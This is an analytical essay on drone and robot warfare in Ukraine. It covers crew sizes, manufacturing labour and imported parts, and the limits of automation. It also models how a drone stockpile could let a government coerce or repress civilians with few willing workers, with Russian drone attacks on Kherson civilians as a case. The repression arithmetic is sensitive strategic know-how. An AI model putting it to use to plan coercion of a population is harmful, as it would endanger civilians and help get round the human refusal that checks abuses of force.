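In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It also cited a Ukrainian expert's account of a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day. Even if the reports were accurate, these drones were a tiny part of the war, since Ukraine alone built an average of more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024. A Ukrainian start-up had also announced the first autonomous missions of a "mothership" drone that carries two smaller attack drones, but the Institute considered it unclear how autonomous the system really was.

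Part of that judgement is now out of date. Lock-on software has gone from disappointing trials to use at scale, and the evidence for drones that select their own targets includes code from a wreck. Most people who follow the subject still do not call it a revolution. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would operate at once within a few years. The same month, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator. But Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How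 AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

The Institute for the Study of War had expected AI drones to begin with targets that have distinctive shapes, such as armoured vehicles and aircraft. The software used at Zaporizhzhia was apparently meant to detect another distinctively shaped target, propane tanks.

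## The crews, mechanics and factories behind an uncrewed weapon

Terminal guidance automates the last seconds of a drone pilot's work, but the pilot is only one member of a crew. Other people carry the drone to its launch point, prepare it, drive the vehicle and repair whatever breaks. Much of this work is done by hand and is hard for robots because it involves careful contact with objects. A drone may therefore require a good deal of dexterity before launch, even though it needs none to hit a truck.

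### Who it takes to fly one drone

An FPV drone team typically has three to six people (Macaulay, 2026, *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot*). The table combines Macaulay's list of roles with a fuller description from RSI Europe, which makes drones and trains crews.

| Role | What the person does | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | Steers the drone, wearing video goggles | Screen |
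| Navigator | Usually leads the team, talks to headquarters and directs the pilot | Screen |
| Technician or explosives engineer | Prepares each drone, sometimes outside cover | Hands |
| Relay pilot, in some teams | Keeps a second drone in the air to pass on the radio signal, and manages its batteries | Screen and hands |
| Driver, in teams that move around | Moves the team and its equipment | Driving |
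| Guards, in some teams | Protect the others | Watching |

The navigator's job takes the most experience. An FPV camera has a narrow view, so the navigator also watches video from a reconnaissance drone and tells the pilot to look behind a building or to the right of a tree. The reconnaissance drone has its own team of two or three. An officer at headquarters coordinates the strikes with artillery and other weapons. Liudvikas Jaškūnas, an analyst at RSI Europe, says that flying six FPVs at once takes six complete teams and some extra coordination, and will until drone swarms are fully mature.

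Each FPV flies only once, so the number of people an army needs depends on how many drones each team uses a day. Macaulay writes that Ukraine aimed to make about 19,000 FPVs a day in 2026 and would need tens of thousands of specialists to operate that many. If every team flew ten a day, 1,900 teams of three to six people could use them all, which would put 5,700 to 11,400 people on duty. The army would need more people than that to allow for rest, training and casualties.

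The spread of drones has created jobs for soldiers. For *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (2025), Matlack, Schwartz and Gill interviewed a Ukrainian soldier whose company had one drone pilot in the winter of 2023. By the autumn of 2024 there were 300 across five battalions, and the soldier thought pilots should make up half the battalion.

Older large drones need far more people. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* puts the number at up to 150–200 for each aircraft, including the maintenance, piloting and targeting crews needed for sustained operations. Only two people control a Reaper at any moment, so others do most of the work. The figure isn't directly comparable with the three to six people for an FPV, because that count leaves out the reconnaissance team and the repair workshop. A large drone can also be reused for years.

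### Handwork between the factory and the front

FPV drones usually arrive from the factory fully assembled, but few are ready to fly. ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026) describes a workshop in Ukraine's 38th Marine Brigade where soldiers modify almost every drone they receive. One of them assembles and solders, another looks after relays and ground equipment, and a third installs software and tests the result. The third soldier, a radio technician in civilian life, says serious factory defects are rare. Most of the work is therefore adaptation, which better factories would not eliminate.

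In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Cat Buchatskiy of Snake Island, a Ukrainian military research group, says soldiers almost always replace a drone's video transmitter because the manufacturer can't know which radio frequencies will still be usable by the time the drone reaches the front. Some units take whole drones apart and rebuild them for their own missions.

Fitting a new radio is a small job, but the soldier in Matlack and colleagues' study said that the unit needed hundreds of FPVs a week, so an opponent who keeps changing the jamming creates manual work as well as desk work. Small batches and changing designs keep this work manual, as they do in civilian factories that still assemble by hand. The technician in the marines' workshop wanted the army to pick a few of the best models and make more of them, which would speed up his work. But Macaulay points out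 that FPVs are easy to jam when they rely on a narrow, predictable set of frequencies, so standard drones might also be easier to stop.

Pilots do some of this work too. The Boryviter military school in Ukraine spends a month teaching them basic engineering along with flying, according to Science at Risk's *The FPV war* (2026). An instructor there says pilots who don't understand antennas and can't change frequencies won't cope with jamming. Software that could fly as well as these pilots would replace only part of their work.

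### One pilot, five bombers

Attempts to cut crews have focused on the people at the screens. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit with heavy bomber drones, uses route-planning software so that one pilot can handle up to five drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The targets are 35 to 60 km away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction, and pilots used to spend most of that time waiting. Now the software flies the route, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. If each strike takes five minutes, five take 25, about as long as one drone's outward flight.

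Reconnaissance offers similar savings. A small drone can fly to an observation point by itself, stay for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the operator only turns the camera. Andrii Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering sells the software, estimates that 70–80% of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. His company benefits if buyers believe this, but the estimate is plausible because watching takes many hours, most of them uneventful.

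RUSI's commentary recommends having an operator tell a group of drones to search an area or investigate something, and then authorise any strike. This is still remote control, but it needs fewer people per drone. Fibre-optic drones can't currently be used this way, because each has its own operator. An army that chooses them to defeat jamming therefore loses most of the labour saving.

Automation can also create work. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, told reporters that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and takes more people. The robot replaces someone who has the easy job of putting a drone on the ground and stepping back, but somebody then has to maintain the robot.

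### How much a smaller crew can save

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation can't save more time than that part took. The same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, applies to crews. If a machine takes over a share *f* of the labour behind each flight, people must still supply the remaining 1 − *f*, so the same number of people can support at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as many flights.

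An illustrative drone crew of four might have a pilot, a navigator, a technician who prepares and repairs the drones, and a driver who also fetches supplies, each doing a quarter of the work. Automating the pilot's and navigator's jobs removes half the labour, but the crew still needs the technician and driver, so output per person can at most double, however good the software is.

| What software takes over | Labour it removes | Most that flights per person can rise |
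| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the pilot's job, so that one pilot handles five drones | 20% | 1.25 times |
| All of the pilot's job | 25% | 1.33 times |
| The pilot's and navigator's jobs | 50% | 2 times |
| Both jobs, plus those of a three-person reconnaissance team that supports the crew | 71% of seven people's work | 3.5 times |

A fivefold increase in output per pilot therefore raises output per crew member by only a quarter, because five bombers need five times as much loading and charging as one. The gain is even smaller for large drones. If ten of the 175 people behind an aircraft took turns flying it, automating their jobs would raise output per person by only about 6%.

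These are upper limits on flights, but armies care more about hits. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software, told reporters that automatic lock-on makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times as effective. If he is right, lock-on alone could raise hits per person up to fourfold, and up to eightfold if software also replaced the pilot and navigator. Better accuracy may save more labour than a smaller crew. Drones with lock-on are also cheaper than more autonomous ones. Chulyk puts the price of a night-flying FPV with lock-on at about $700, against $2,000–3,000 for one that could find and destroy a target as part of a swarm.

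The calculation also assumes that everyone in the crew is busy. If the technician spent half the day waiting for the pilot, software that let the crew fly more often would use up that spare time before the technician became the bottleneck. But a crew under fire can't always work at full speed, and RSI Europe warns that smaller teams work more slowly and make more mistakes.

The crew that remains after automation does mostly manual work. Engineers could reduce this work by redesigning the weapon, as factories redesign a product to suit a machine. A sealed, ready-to-fly drone could be stored in a box for months and launch from it on command. Workers would still have to prepare the drone, but they could do so in a workshop far from the front, long before anyone decided to use it. This is difficult in Ukraine because radios and software change so often that a drone stored for months might no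 longer work.

### Ground robots as porters

Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry things. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of them, about 95% of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat. Their monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. A soldier carrying 25 kg at a time would need 12,000 trips to move 300 tons.

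Ground robots across Ukraine's armed forces completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, or more than 1,000 a day. Units log each mission in Delta, and Brave1 verifies it, as with drone strikes. These records are much better than those for most military robots, although a mission can be a short delivery or an all-night journey.

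The supply work that robots have taken over is dangerous. Trucks can bring supplies only part of the way because drones watch the roads near the front. People then move the loads to pickups, to smaller vehicles such as motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. A robot replaces the last and most exposed part of this chain. Heavy flying drones already deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions.

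In March 2026 a robot near Pokrovsk fetched a wounded soldier along a route that commanders considered too dangerous for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip, about 12 km each way, took 12 hours, an average of about 2 km/h. The robot survived a hit from an FPV drone and a loss of contact. A stretcher party might have been faster, but it would have exposed several more people for hours.

These robots carry no crew, but they are mostly driven by remote operators. Oleh Fedoryshyn of the manufacturer DevDroid said his company's robots drive themselves only over short stretches where the radio link fails, before the operator takes over again. Frontline tracks are harder for an autopilot than a motorway because they have craters and no road markings. A 12-hour journey under remote control still requires 12 hours of an operator's time, even if the operator is in a shelter.

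Soldiers also have to load boxes onto the robot, unload them, and lift aboard any casualty who can't climb on. The mission totals don't include any of these hours, or the hours mechanics spend on repairs. A photograph that UNITED24 Media published with the totals shows soldiers helping a robot that has driven onto sandy ground beside a road. Soldiers can easily do this near Kramatorsk, but at the end of a delivery route it would expose them to the danger the robot was meant to spare them.

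Mines, drones or gunfire destroy many robots before they ever need mending, and factories have to build the replacements. Robots at the front therefore reduce the demand for porters partly by increasing the demand for factory workers. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The first six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him out after a journey of 64 km. Ukraine was right to sacrifice six machines for one life, but factory workers had to build all seven. Bodnar reports in *Ministry of Defence has procured more than 22,000 ground-based drones* that the ministry contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025.

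### Weapons made by hand

This dependence on factories is a serious objection to the claim that force could be automated first. If people still make drones by hand, automating force only moves the labour from the front to the factory, where workers could stop the supply of drones by going on strike.

Drone assembly is the kind of work that is hard to automate. *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) describes how Vyrii Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer, assembles drones on lines of nine people who each do one part of the job. One assembles the frame, the next mounts the motors, another does the wiring, and so on. An inspector checks every drone at the end and sends faulty ones back to the assembler. Previously, each worker built whole drones and finished four to six a day.

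The line produces a drone every three minutes, so its nine assemblers and one inspector spend a combined 30 minutes on each. The old method took 80 to 120 minutes of labour per drone, assuming an eight-hour day. Dividing up the work let Vyrii cut the labour by about two-thirds or more without robots.

Half an hour covers only the final assembly line. Other people solder circuit boards, run the warehouse, manage the staff and design the next version. Matlack and colleagues cite a figure of up to 45 minutes for the soldering alone. Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine’s FPV drone production nearly sixfold behind Russia’s amidst engineers shortage* (2023) that raising output from 50,000 to 200,000 FPVs a month would take 5,000 more engineers. That is 30 more drones a month for each added engineer, or about five hours of work per drone. Production methods have improved since, so five hours may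 now be too high, but it is probably closer to the total than half an hour.

A crew of four that spends an hour preparing, flying and reporting on each FPV uses four hours of labour. On these rough figures, making an FPV takes about as much work as flying it, not counting the work of the people abroad who make its parts.

Public figures for Ukraine's total drone output differ because some describe plans or capacity rather than actual production. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* lists 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and cites a deputy defence minister for the plan to build 7 million in 2026. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year. By July, Zelenskyy was saying the country made 10 million drones a year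 and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The EU commissioner Andrius Kubilius estimated that Russia was ready to use between seven and nine million drones in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia could field up to 9 million drones in 2026*.

Purchases show the trend more reliably than the total. By 11 October 2026, Ukraine's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as by the same date a year earlier, and deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). The agency signed contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of the year, with FPVs the largest share (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*).

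### A small workforce that is easy to replace

If each drone takes five hours of labour, 10 million drones take 50 million hours, or about 28,000 people working 1,800 hours a year. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Ukraine's armed forces. If final assembly takes half an hour per drone, it would need about 2,800 people. A government can give a workforce of this size good pay and special privileges more easily than it can satisfy a whole industrial population.

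A small workforce can still have a lot of power if nobody else can do the job. A few thousand air traffic controllers, for example, can ground a country's airlines. But drone assemblers are easier to replace. The technician in the marines' workshop told ArmyInform that even someone without a specialised background can now build a decent FPV. A drone instructor who spoke to Matlack and colleagues compared assembly to "advanced Lego" and knew grandmothers who had produced hundreds of drones.

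New drone assemblers can appear quickly, as volunteers in Ukraine have shown. Early in the full-scale invasion, the army bought too few drones and the public raised money for more. Many private assembly groups then sprang up, some in home workshops, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. But these volunteers wanted to help their country survive. A government using drones against its own people might find fewer volunteers to make them.

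A government could staff its weapons factories with people who find it harder to refuse. According to the Greek news outlet Proto Thema, Russia's drone factory at Alabuga employs students and migrants, who reportedly work long hours and face strict penalties. Apprentices and migrants start at about $820 a month, while specialised workers can earn up to $3,480. The difference in pay suggests that even there, some workers are hard to replace.

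Ordinary assemblers can be scarce too when the whole country is at war. In *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026), Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer BlueBird Tech, says staff are increasingly hard to find and wages are rising sharply. His industry spreads production over dozens of sites with 30 to 50 people each, because a single large factory would be an easy target for missiles. This also makes it harder for one walkout to stop production, but it gives managers more sites to supervise. Other manufacturers have large plants, many underground, with hundreds of employees.

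### Imported parts

A government can also avoid depending on its own workers by buying weapons or parts from abroad. Foreign factory workers have little stake in a strike or uprising elsewhere, and may not know where their products are going. Buchatskiy estimates that 99% of Ukraine's drones go through final assembly in the country, but many of their components are imported. Zarubin's company buys materials for 3D printing, circuit-board components and radio parts from China.

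Imports replace one dependence with another. Chinese manufacturers take one to three months to fill an order, and bulky items such as batteries can then take up to three more months to arrive by sea. Legal restrictions prevent the manufacturers from dealing directly with Ukraine, so orders go through companies in Europe or the United States. In The Public's *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production*, Pavlo Palisa, a military adviser to Zelenskyy, calls any dependence on imports a source of weakness.

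Ukraine now makes its own flight controllers, motor controllers and video transmitters, according to Science at Risk. Ukrainian factories also make motors, but the magnets inside them still come from China because Ukraine has no industrial deposits of the necessary ore. A country can therefore control nearly all of a drone's assembly and still be unable to finish it if a foreign supplier withholds one material.

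Relying on foreign suppliers may still suit a ruler who fears unrest at home. A foreign government can cut off supplies, but it may care more about the sale than about how the buyer treats protesters. Buchatskiy says Chinese companies sell to both sides in the war in Ukraine, and that 30–40% of Ukrainian manufacturers don't see dependence on them as a threat.

### How long a stockpile lasts

The best reply to the objection is that a weapon made today can be used next year. Workers who refuse to build more drones can't take back the ones already in a warehouse. How long the stock lasts depends on how many weapons the government uses each day, which differs enormously between war and repression.

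A stock of 100,000 FPV drones would last just over five days if Ukraine used them as fast as it planned to make them in 2026, about 19,000 a day. If a government used 100 a day against its own population, the same stock would last 1,000 days, or almost three years. Few labour strikes last nearly that long. At five hours per drone, about 280 people could build the whole stock in a year, and they could finish before any unrest began.

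Repression uses fewer weapons than war because the other side is usually unarmed. Soldiers hide, jam drones and shoot them down, so an army may need several drones for each hit. Protesters have to gather in the open to be effective, and most of them cannot stop a drone. Many will leave once they believe the government will use force, even if it never does. Police can also use the same cameras and vehicles every day, whereas an FPV drone is gone after one flight.

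A crackdown would take far fewer drones than a war. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have been killed during the protests in Bangladesh in the summer of 2024, most of them shot by the security forces. At ten drones per death, that would have taken 14,000 drones, less than a day's planned production in Ukraine. Counting the thousands of people who were injured would still leave the number far below the scale of a war.

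The stock would run out sooner if the opposition took up arms. Rebels with jammers and drones could force the government to use many more weapons and to keep changing their radios, so in a civil war the government would soon need factories again. Drone batteries also deteriorate in storage and have to be charged, so a strike at power stations could disrupt a drone force sooner than a strike at the drone factory, unless the army had its own generators and fuel.

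Governments have long kept stocks of rifles and ammunition, so arms workers have rarely been able to disarm them quickly, but soldiers can do so by refusing to fire. In Bangladesh, the security forces still had plenty of ammunition when the army declined to enforce a curfew by shooting at crowds, and the prime minister fled the country.

Human drone crews can refuse in the same way. In the example of 100 drones a day, ten crews of four could each fly ten drones, and any of those 40 people could walk out. Automating piloting and navigation would leave 20 technicians and drivers, who could still stop the drones the same day by refusing to charge or prepare them. But a ruler would find it far easier to pick 20 willing people than to keep a whole army willing. Those 20 could carry out only the drone strikes, and the ruler would still need thousands of police and soldiers to arrest people and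 control the streets.

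## What machines can obtain by threat

A government with a large stock of drones could kill many of its opponents without an army, but governments mostly want people to do things, such as go home, return to work or hand over a wanted man. How far machines can replace soldiers and police therefore depends partly on what people do when a machine threatens them.

### Taking and threatening

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. An army that kills the defenders of a bridge and drives across is using brute force, which takes or destroys what the army wants whatever its victims decide. The power to hurt works only if somebody gives in, as when the army shells a town until the defenders abandon the bridge. Schelling thought this power worked best when it was held in reserve as a threat.

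He also distinguished deterrence, which stops people from doing something, from compellence, a word he coined for making them do something. Deterrence suits machines. A border gun can wait for years, and anyone who crosses the line has plainly ignored the threat. Compelling people is harder. The threatener has to set a deadline, because the victims could otherwise put off obeying forever. The threatener also often has to start doing harm and then stop once they obey. The machine or its operator must therefore recognise obedience, which is easy if the order is to walk out of a building but hard if it is to stop feeding rebels.

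Deterrence and compellence both depend on a promise not to harm those who comply. As Schelling pointed out, "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe.

### When it pays to obey

A simple calculation shows why the promise matters. Let c be the cost of obeying and h the harm that the threatener can do. Let p be the chance of suffering that harm after refusing, and q the chance of suffering it anyway. Refusing costs ph on average, and obeying costs c + qh. A person who wants to keep the cost down will obey if c + qh is less than ph, which means that

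c < (p − q)h

The table applies this to a person for whom obeying costs 20. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | h | p | q | (p − q)h | Result when c = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The threatener mostly spares people who obey | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | Obeys |
| The threatener often hits people who obey | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | Refuses |
| The same, with much worse harm | 250 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25 | Obeys |
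| The same harm as at first, with more weapons used just as carelessly | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | Refuses |
| The threatener mostly spares people who obey, but this person can refuse and hide | 100 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 15 | Refuses |

Greater lethality can make up for careless targeting, but only if obeying still lowers a person's chance of being hit. If the weapons hit people who obey as often as those who refuse (p = q), making them deadlier or sending more of them won't make it worthwhile to obey. An effective threat therefore requires discrimination, to find the people who refuse, and restraint, to leave the others alone.

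People under attack don't do calculations like these, and they can misjudge every number. Some refuse on principle. If someone would rather die than obey, their c is larger than h, so a threat of death won't make them obey.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas reached a similar conclusion in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), which draws heavily on villages in Greece in the 1940s. He distinguished selective violence, which punishes individuals for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which hits people because of where they live or which group they belong to. He argued that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire because innocence no longer protects anyone. People may then find it safer to join the other side, which can offer them weapons or shelter.

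Selective violence requires information. In Kalyvas's account, much of this information comes from people who denounce their neighbours, mainly where an armed group controls the area well enough to protect informers from revenge. This is a problem for an army of machines, because a camera can show a man carrying a rifle but not who gave him dinner. Phone records and face recognition could replace some informers, but they would work poorly against people who leave their phones at home and talk indoors.

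The evidence against indiscriminate violence is mixed. In a 2009 study, Jason Lyall found that rebel attacks fell by about 24% in Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled, relative to similar villages that it had not. But Kalyvas, Matthew Kocher and Thomas Pepinsky found that the American bombing of South Vietnam shifted control of hamlets towards the communist rebels. Kalyvas does accept that indiscriminate violence can work when the other side is too weak to protect anybody.

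Cheap drones make threats more believable, because whoever makes the threat can carry it out without risking a soldier or an expensive aircraft. But their low cost also removes a reason for restraint. A crew that receives new drones every day doesn't have to save them for important targets, as a commander with ten missiles would, and can use one to chase a cyclist.

### Drones over Kherson

Russian forces withdrew from the city of Kherson to the opposite bank of the Dnipro in November 2022. Their drone crews have since hunted civilians in the city from there, and investigators have documented the attacks in unusual detail. Kherson is therefore a good test of what armed machines can make a population do, though not of full autonomy, because people fly the drones and choose the victims.

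Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents at least 45 deliberate drone attacks on civilians and civilian property there between June and December 2024. It describes a drone that followed a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle for nearly 300 metres, then dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib.

The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) covers more than 300 km along the river, including parts of two neighbouring regions. It cites local authorities who counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured by short-range drones since July 2024. The investigators interviewed 226 people and identified where 247 of the videos were filmed. They could not complete an inquiry into Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks, partly because Russia did not answer their requests for access.

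The attacks continued in 2026. Targets in August included a mechanic cycling to work and a garbage truck, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones*. In October the region's governor said that drones struck up to 6,500 times a week (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*). Most of these strikes can't have hurt anyone. Local officials say that weapons of all kinds kill or injure about 20 people a day in the city.

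Similar attacks happen along the whole front. The Institute for the Study of War collected reports of 117 FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025, including 47 in the Kharkiv region. Only one was in the Kherson region, where other evidence shows such strikes were common, so the collection must have missed many.

The UN commission concluded that the attacks along the river were meant to spread terror and formed part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out. It classed them as the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the attacks also serve a military purpose, because Russian troops can enter a settlement more easily once its residents have gone.

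The drones used in these attacks sent live video, and the commission found that their crews watched neighbourhoods for long periods and could identify their targets as civilian. Poor cameras therefore can't explain the attacks. The crews could tell targets apart, as an effective threat requires, but they didn't use that ability to spare people.

### Obeying, hiding and leaving

Russian drone units and channels close to them told residents to limit their movements or leave. One unit warned civilians near the front to avoid travelling by car or bicycle, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In May 2025 a Telegram channel published a map marking Kherson as a "red zone".

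Residents who kept off the roads gained little safety. The UN commission found that drones often struck homes after operators merely noticed movement around them. One woman stopped hanging her laundry outside because it would show that somebody lived there. In the calculation, q was high for people who stayed at home, so they had less reason to obey the warning about vehicles.

Although the attacks made no distinction among residents, people were much safer if they left the area, because a short-range drone can't follow them to a distant city. An attacker who wants to empty a place doesn't need to know anything about the people in it, so indiscriminate violence may drive people out even when it would fail to make them cooperate.

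Even leaving carried risks. In October 2026, Russian forces hit civilians evacuating another front-line town, as UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Strike Civilian Evacuation Column Leaving Kupiansk* reports. People who get away are still within reach of missiles and larger drones. Long-range weapons caused 55% of civilian casualties in Ukraine that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

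Many people stayed and made themselves harder to find. Human Rights Watch's *Listen, Run, Hide* describes a couple who owned a grocery shop in Antonivka, a suburb of Kherson. Each morning the husband drove his wife to a roundabout at the edge of the suburb, and she walked the last kilometre because a vehicle was more likely to attract a drone. Other residents told the UN commission that they hid their generators. Such precautions lower p, which makes it less risky to refuse to leave.

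Thousands of others did leave, and local authorities told the commission that some areas were almost empty. Those who remained were mainly older people, those who couldn't move easily or afford to go, and those looking after relatives or property. c was high for these groups. Some residents left only after drones had destroyed their homes. The destruction made p more vivid and also lowered c, since they no longer had a house to lose. If h is 100, p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, a woman whose c is 60 will stay. If a fire then destroys the house that kept her there and c falls to 30, she will leave.

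By September 2026 almost 80% of the city's pre-war population of about 283,000 had gone, an official said in ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026). Some had fled in the first days of the invasion, long before the drone attacks began, and artillery, missiles and bombs have also hit the city, so drones cannot explain all the departures. Roughly 57,000 people remained, even though about one in eight of them would be killed or injured within a year if casualties continued at 20 a day and no one was hit twice.

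Russia has not regained Kherson. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the attacks show residents that Russian forces are "still present" even though their soldiers have gone. But the attacks don't let Russia collect taxes there, run the schools or conscript young men. Most people who left the city after 2022 moved further into Ukrainian-controlled territory, so Russia reduced the city's population without bringing any of those people under its own rule.

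The drone crews could hold their fire when ordered to. During a temporary ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, UN monitors documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the Kherson region, though they continued to document casualties from mines. Drones are better instruments of coercion than mines because their crews can keep a promise to stop.

### Keeping the enemy out

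A government or army that wants more than an empty area has to hold it. This can mean either preventing the enemy from using the ground or controlling what happens there. Machines already do much of the work of keeping the enemy out.

*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors Ukraine had at most 12 fighters for every 5 to 10 km of front. That is about one or two per kilometre, compared with the 24 that South Korea plans to keep on each kilometre of its border, where there is no fighting. Drones, sensors, mines, ground robots and artillery make up for the missing infantry, but the 12 fighters don't include the crews who operate these weapons. Livingstone also describes brigades at half strength or less, so Ukraine's lines are thin at least partly because it is short of soldiers, not just because machines have replaced them.

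The machines did not stop Russia from advancing either. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, put Russian losses in the Donetsk region at 156 soldiers for each square kilometre gained. He thought that more than 200 would make further advance impossible. By his own account, Ukraine was inflicting heavy losses but had not yet deterred the Russian army from advancing.

### Assaults by robots

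In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using armed ground robots and flying drones without infantry beside them. Bidochko calls this Ukraine's first fully robotised operation. Soldiers planned the attack and drove the machines remotely, so it was not automated. Khartiia still describes supply as its robots' most important job.

In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea. The robot drove ashore and fired at targets with a remotely operated machine gun that had AI-assisted aiming. Ukraine's 123rd Brigade ran the operation, and its fighters believed it was the first of its kind. Ukrainian commandos had raided the spit in August 2024, destroying equipment before they withdrew. The robot replaced the people who would have been most exposed in a raid, but Bidochko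 doesn't report that the robot held any ground.

A much larger attack followed near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, where Russian channels reported 28 armed robots operated by Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Eight were built to blow themselves up and the rest carried launchers, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, published on 6 November 2026. The Russian sources said their side repelled the attack.

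Ukraine sent remotely controlled armed robots against Russian lines without infantry, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). The outlet reports that Russian forces used FPV drones and dropped munitions to stop them. It adds that hills and vegetation make it harder to maintain radio links with ground robots than with aircraft. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won, but suggests that the next 28 robots might get through because Ukraine is building them by the tens of thousands.

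The attacker again benefits from repeated attempts, but this helps more with destroying a position than with keeping one, because a robot holding a position has to survive for as long as the army wants to stay. A smaller assault in May, with three robots from the 100th Mechanised Brigade, had delivered explosives to a Russian shelter. Blowing up a shelter is an act of brute force that doesn't require anyone to remain afterwards.

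The same Third Army Corps recaptured more than 176 square kilometres around Lyman in September and October 2026, 24 Канал reports. According to Mykola Zinkevych, one of its commanders, robots did up to 80% of the supply work and 90% of the evacuation of wounded soldiers, and replaced about 6,000 infantrymen in the most dangerous places. So the robots mainly carried supplies and casualties for the soldiers who took the ground.

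Robots can hold a position for a while if people support them. Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade says one of its robots, armed with a machine gun, held part of the line for about 45 days. Soldiers drove it remotely and had to reload and service it. It could stop Russian soldiers from walking through, but it couldn't search a cellar where they might be hiding.

### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed machines since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island waved white flags at an American Pioneer drone. The drone was unarmed, but the Iraqis had learned that shells from a battleship tended to follow it, so the threat came from the battleship's guns and the people who aimed them.

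Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines while Russian forces fired at him. In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade said that its flying drones and ground robots had attacked a Russian fortification until the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Drones then led them to Ukrainian positions.

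These surrenders fit the compliance condition well. A man in a dugout with a drone overhead has a high p. He will come out only if he thinks the crew will spare him, and a crew that can see and answer him can convince him that it will. But the crew can't control all of q, because his own side may shoot him for surrendering.

They also show how much a machine can compel when people operate it well. The soldiers left their shelter, stopped fighting and walked where the drone led them, without anybody touching them. Ukrainian soldiers then had to search them for weapons, treat their injuries and guard them. A soldier too badly wounded to walk can't follow the drone, even if he wants to surrender.

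### Police drones

Police have used drones against crowds, with mixed results. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza fence in 2018. The gas could force people back from a spot, but the protests continued most weeks until the end of 2019.

In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers who were trying to march to Delhi. The farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. The drones, along with concrete barriers and large numbers of officers, helped to stop most of the farmers from crossing the state border, but they camped at the crossing for over a year. It took police officers from neighbouring Punjab to clear the camp, which they did in March 2025 by detaining the farmers' leaders and putting protesters on buses.

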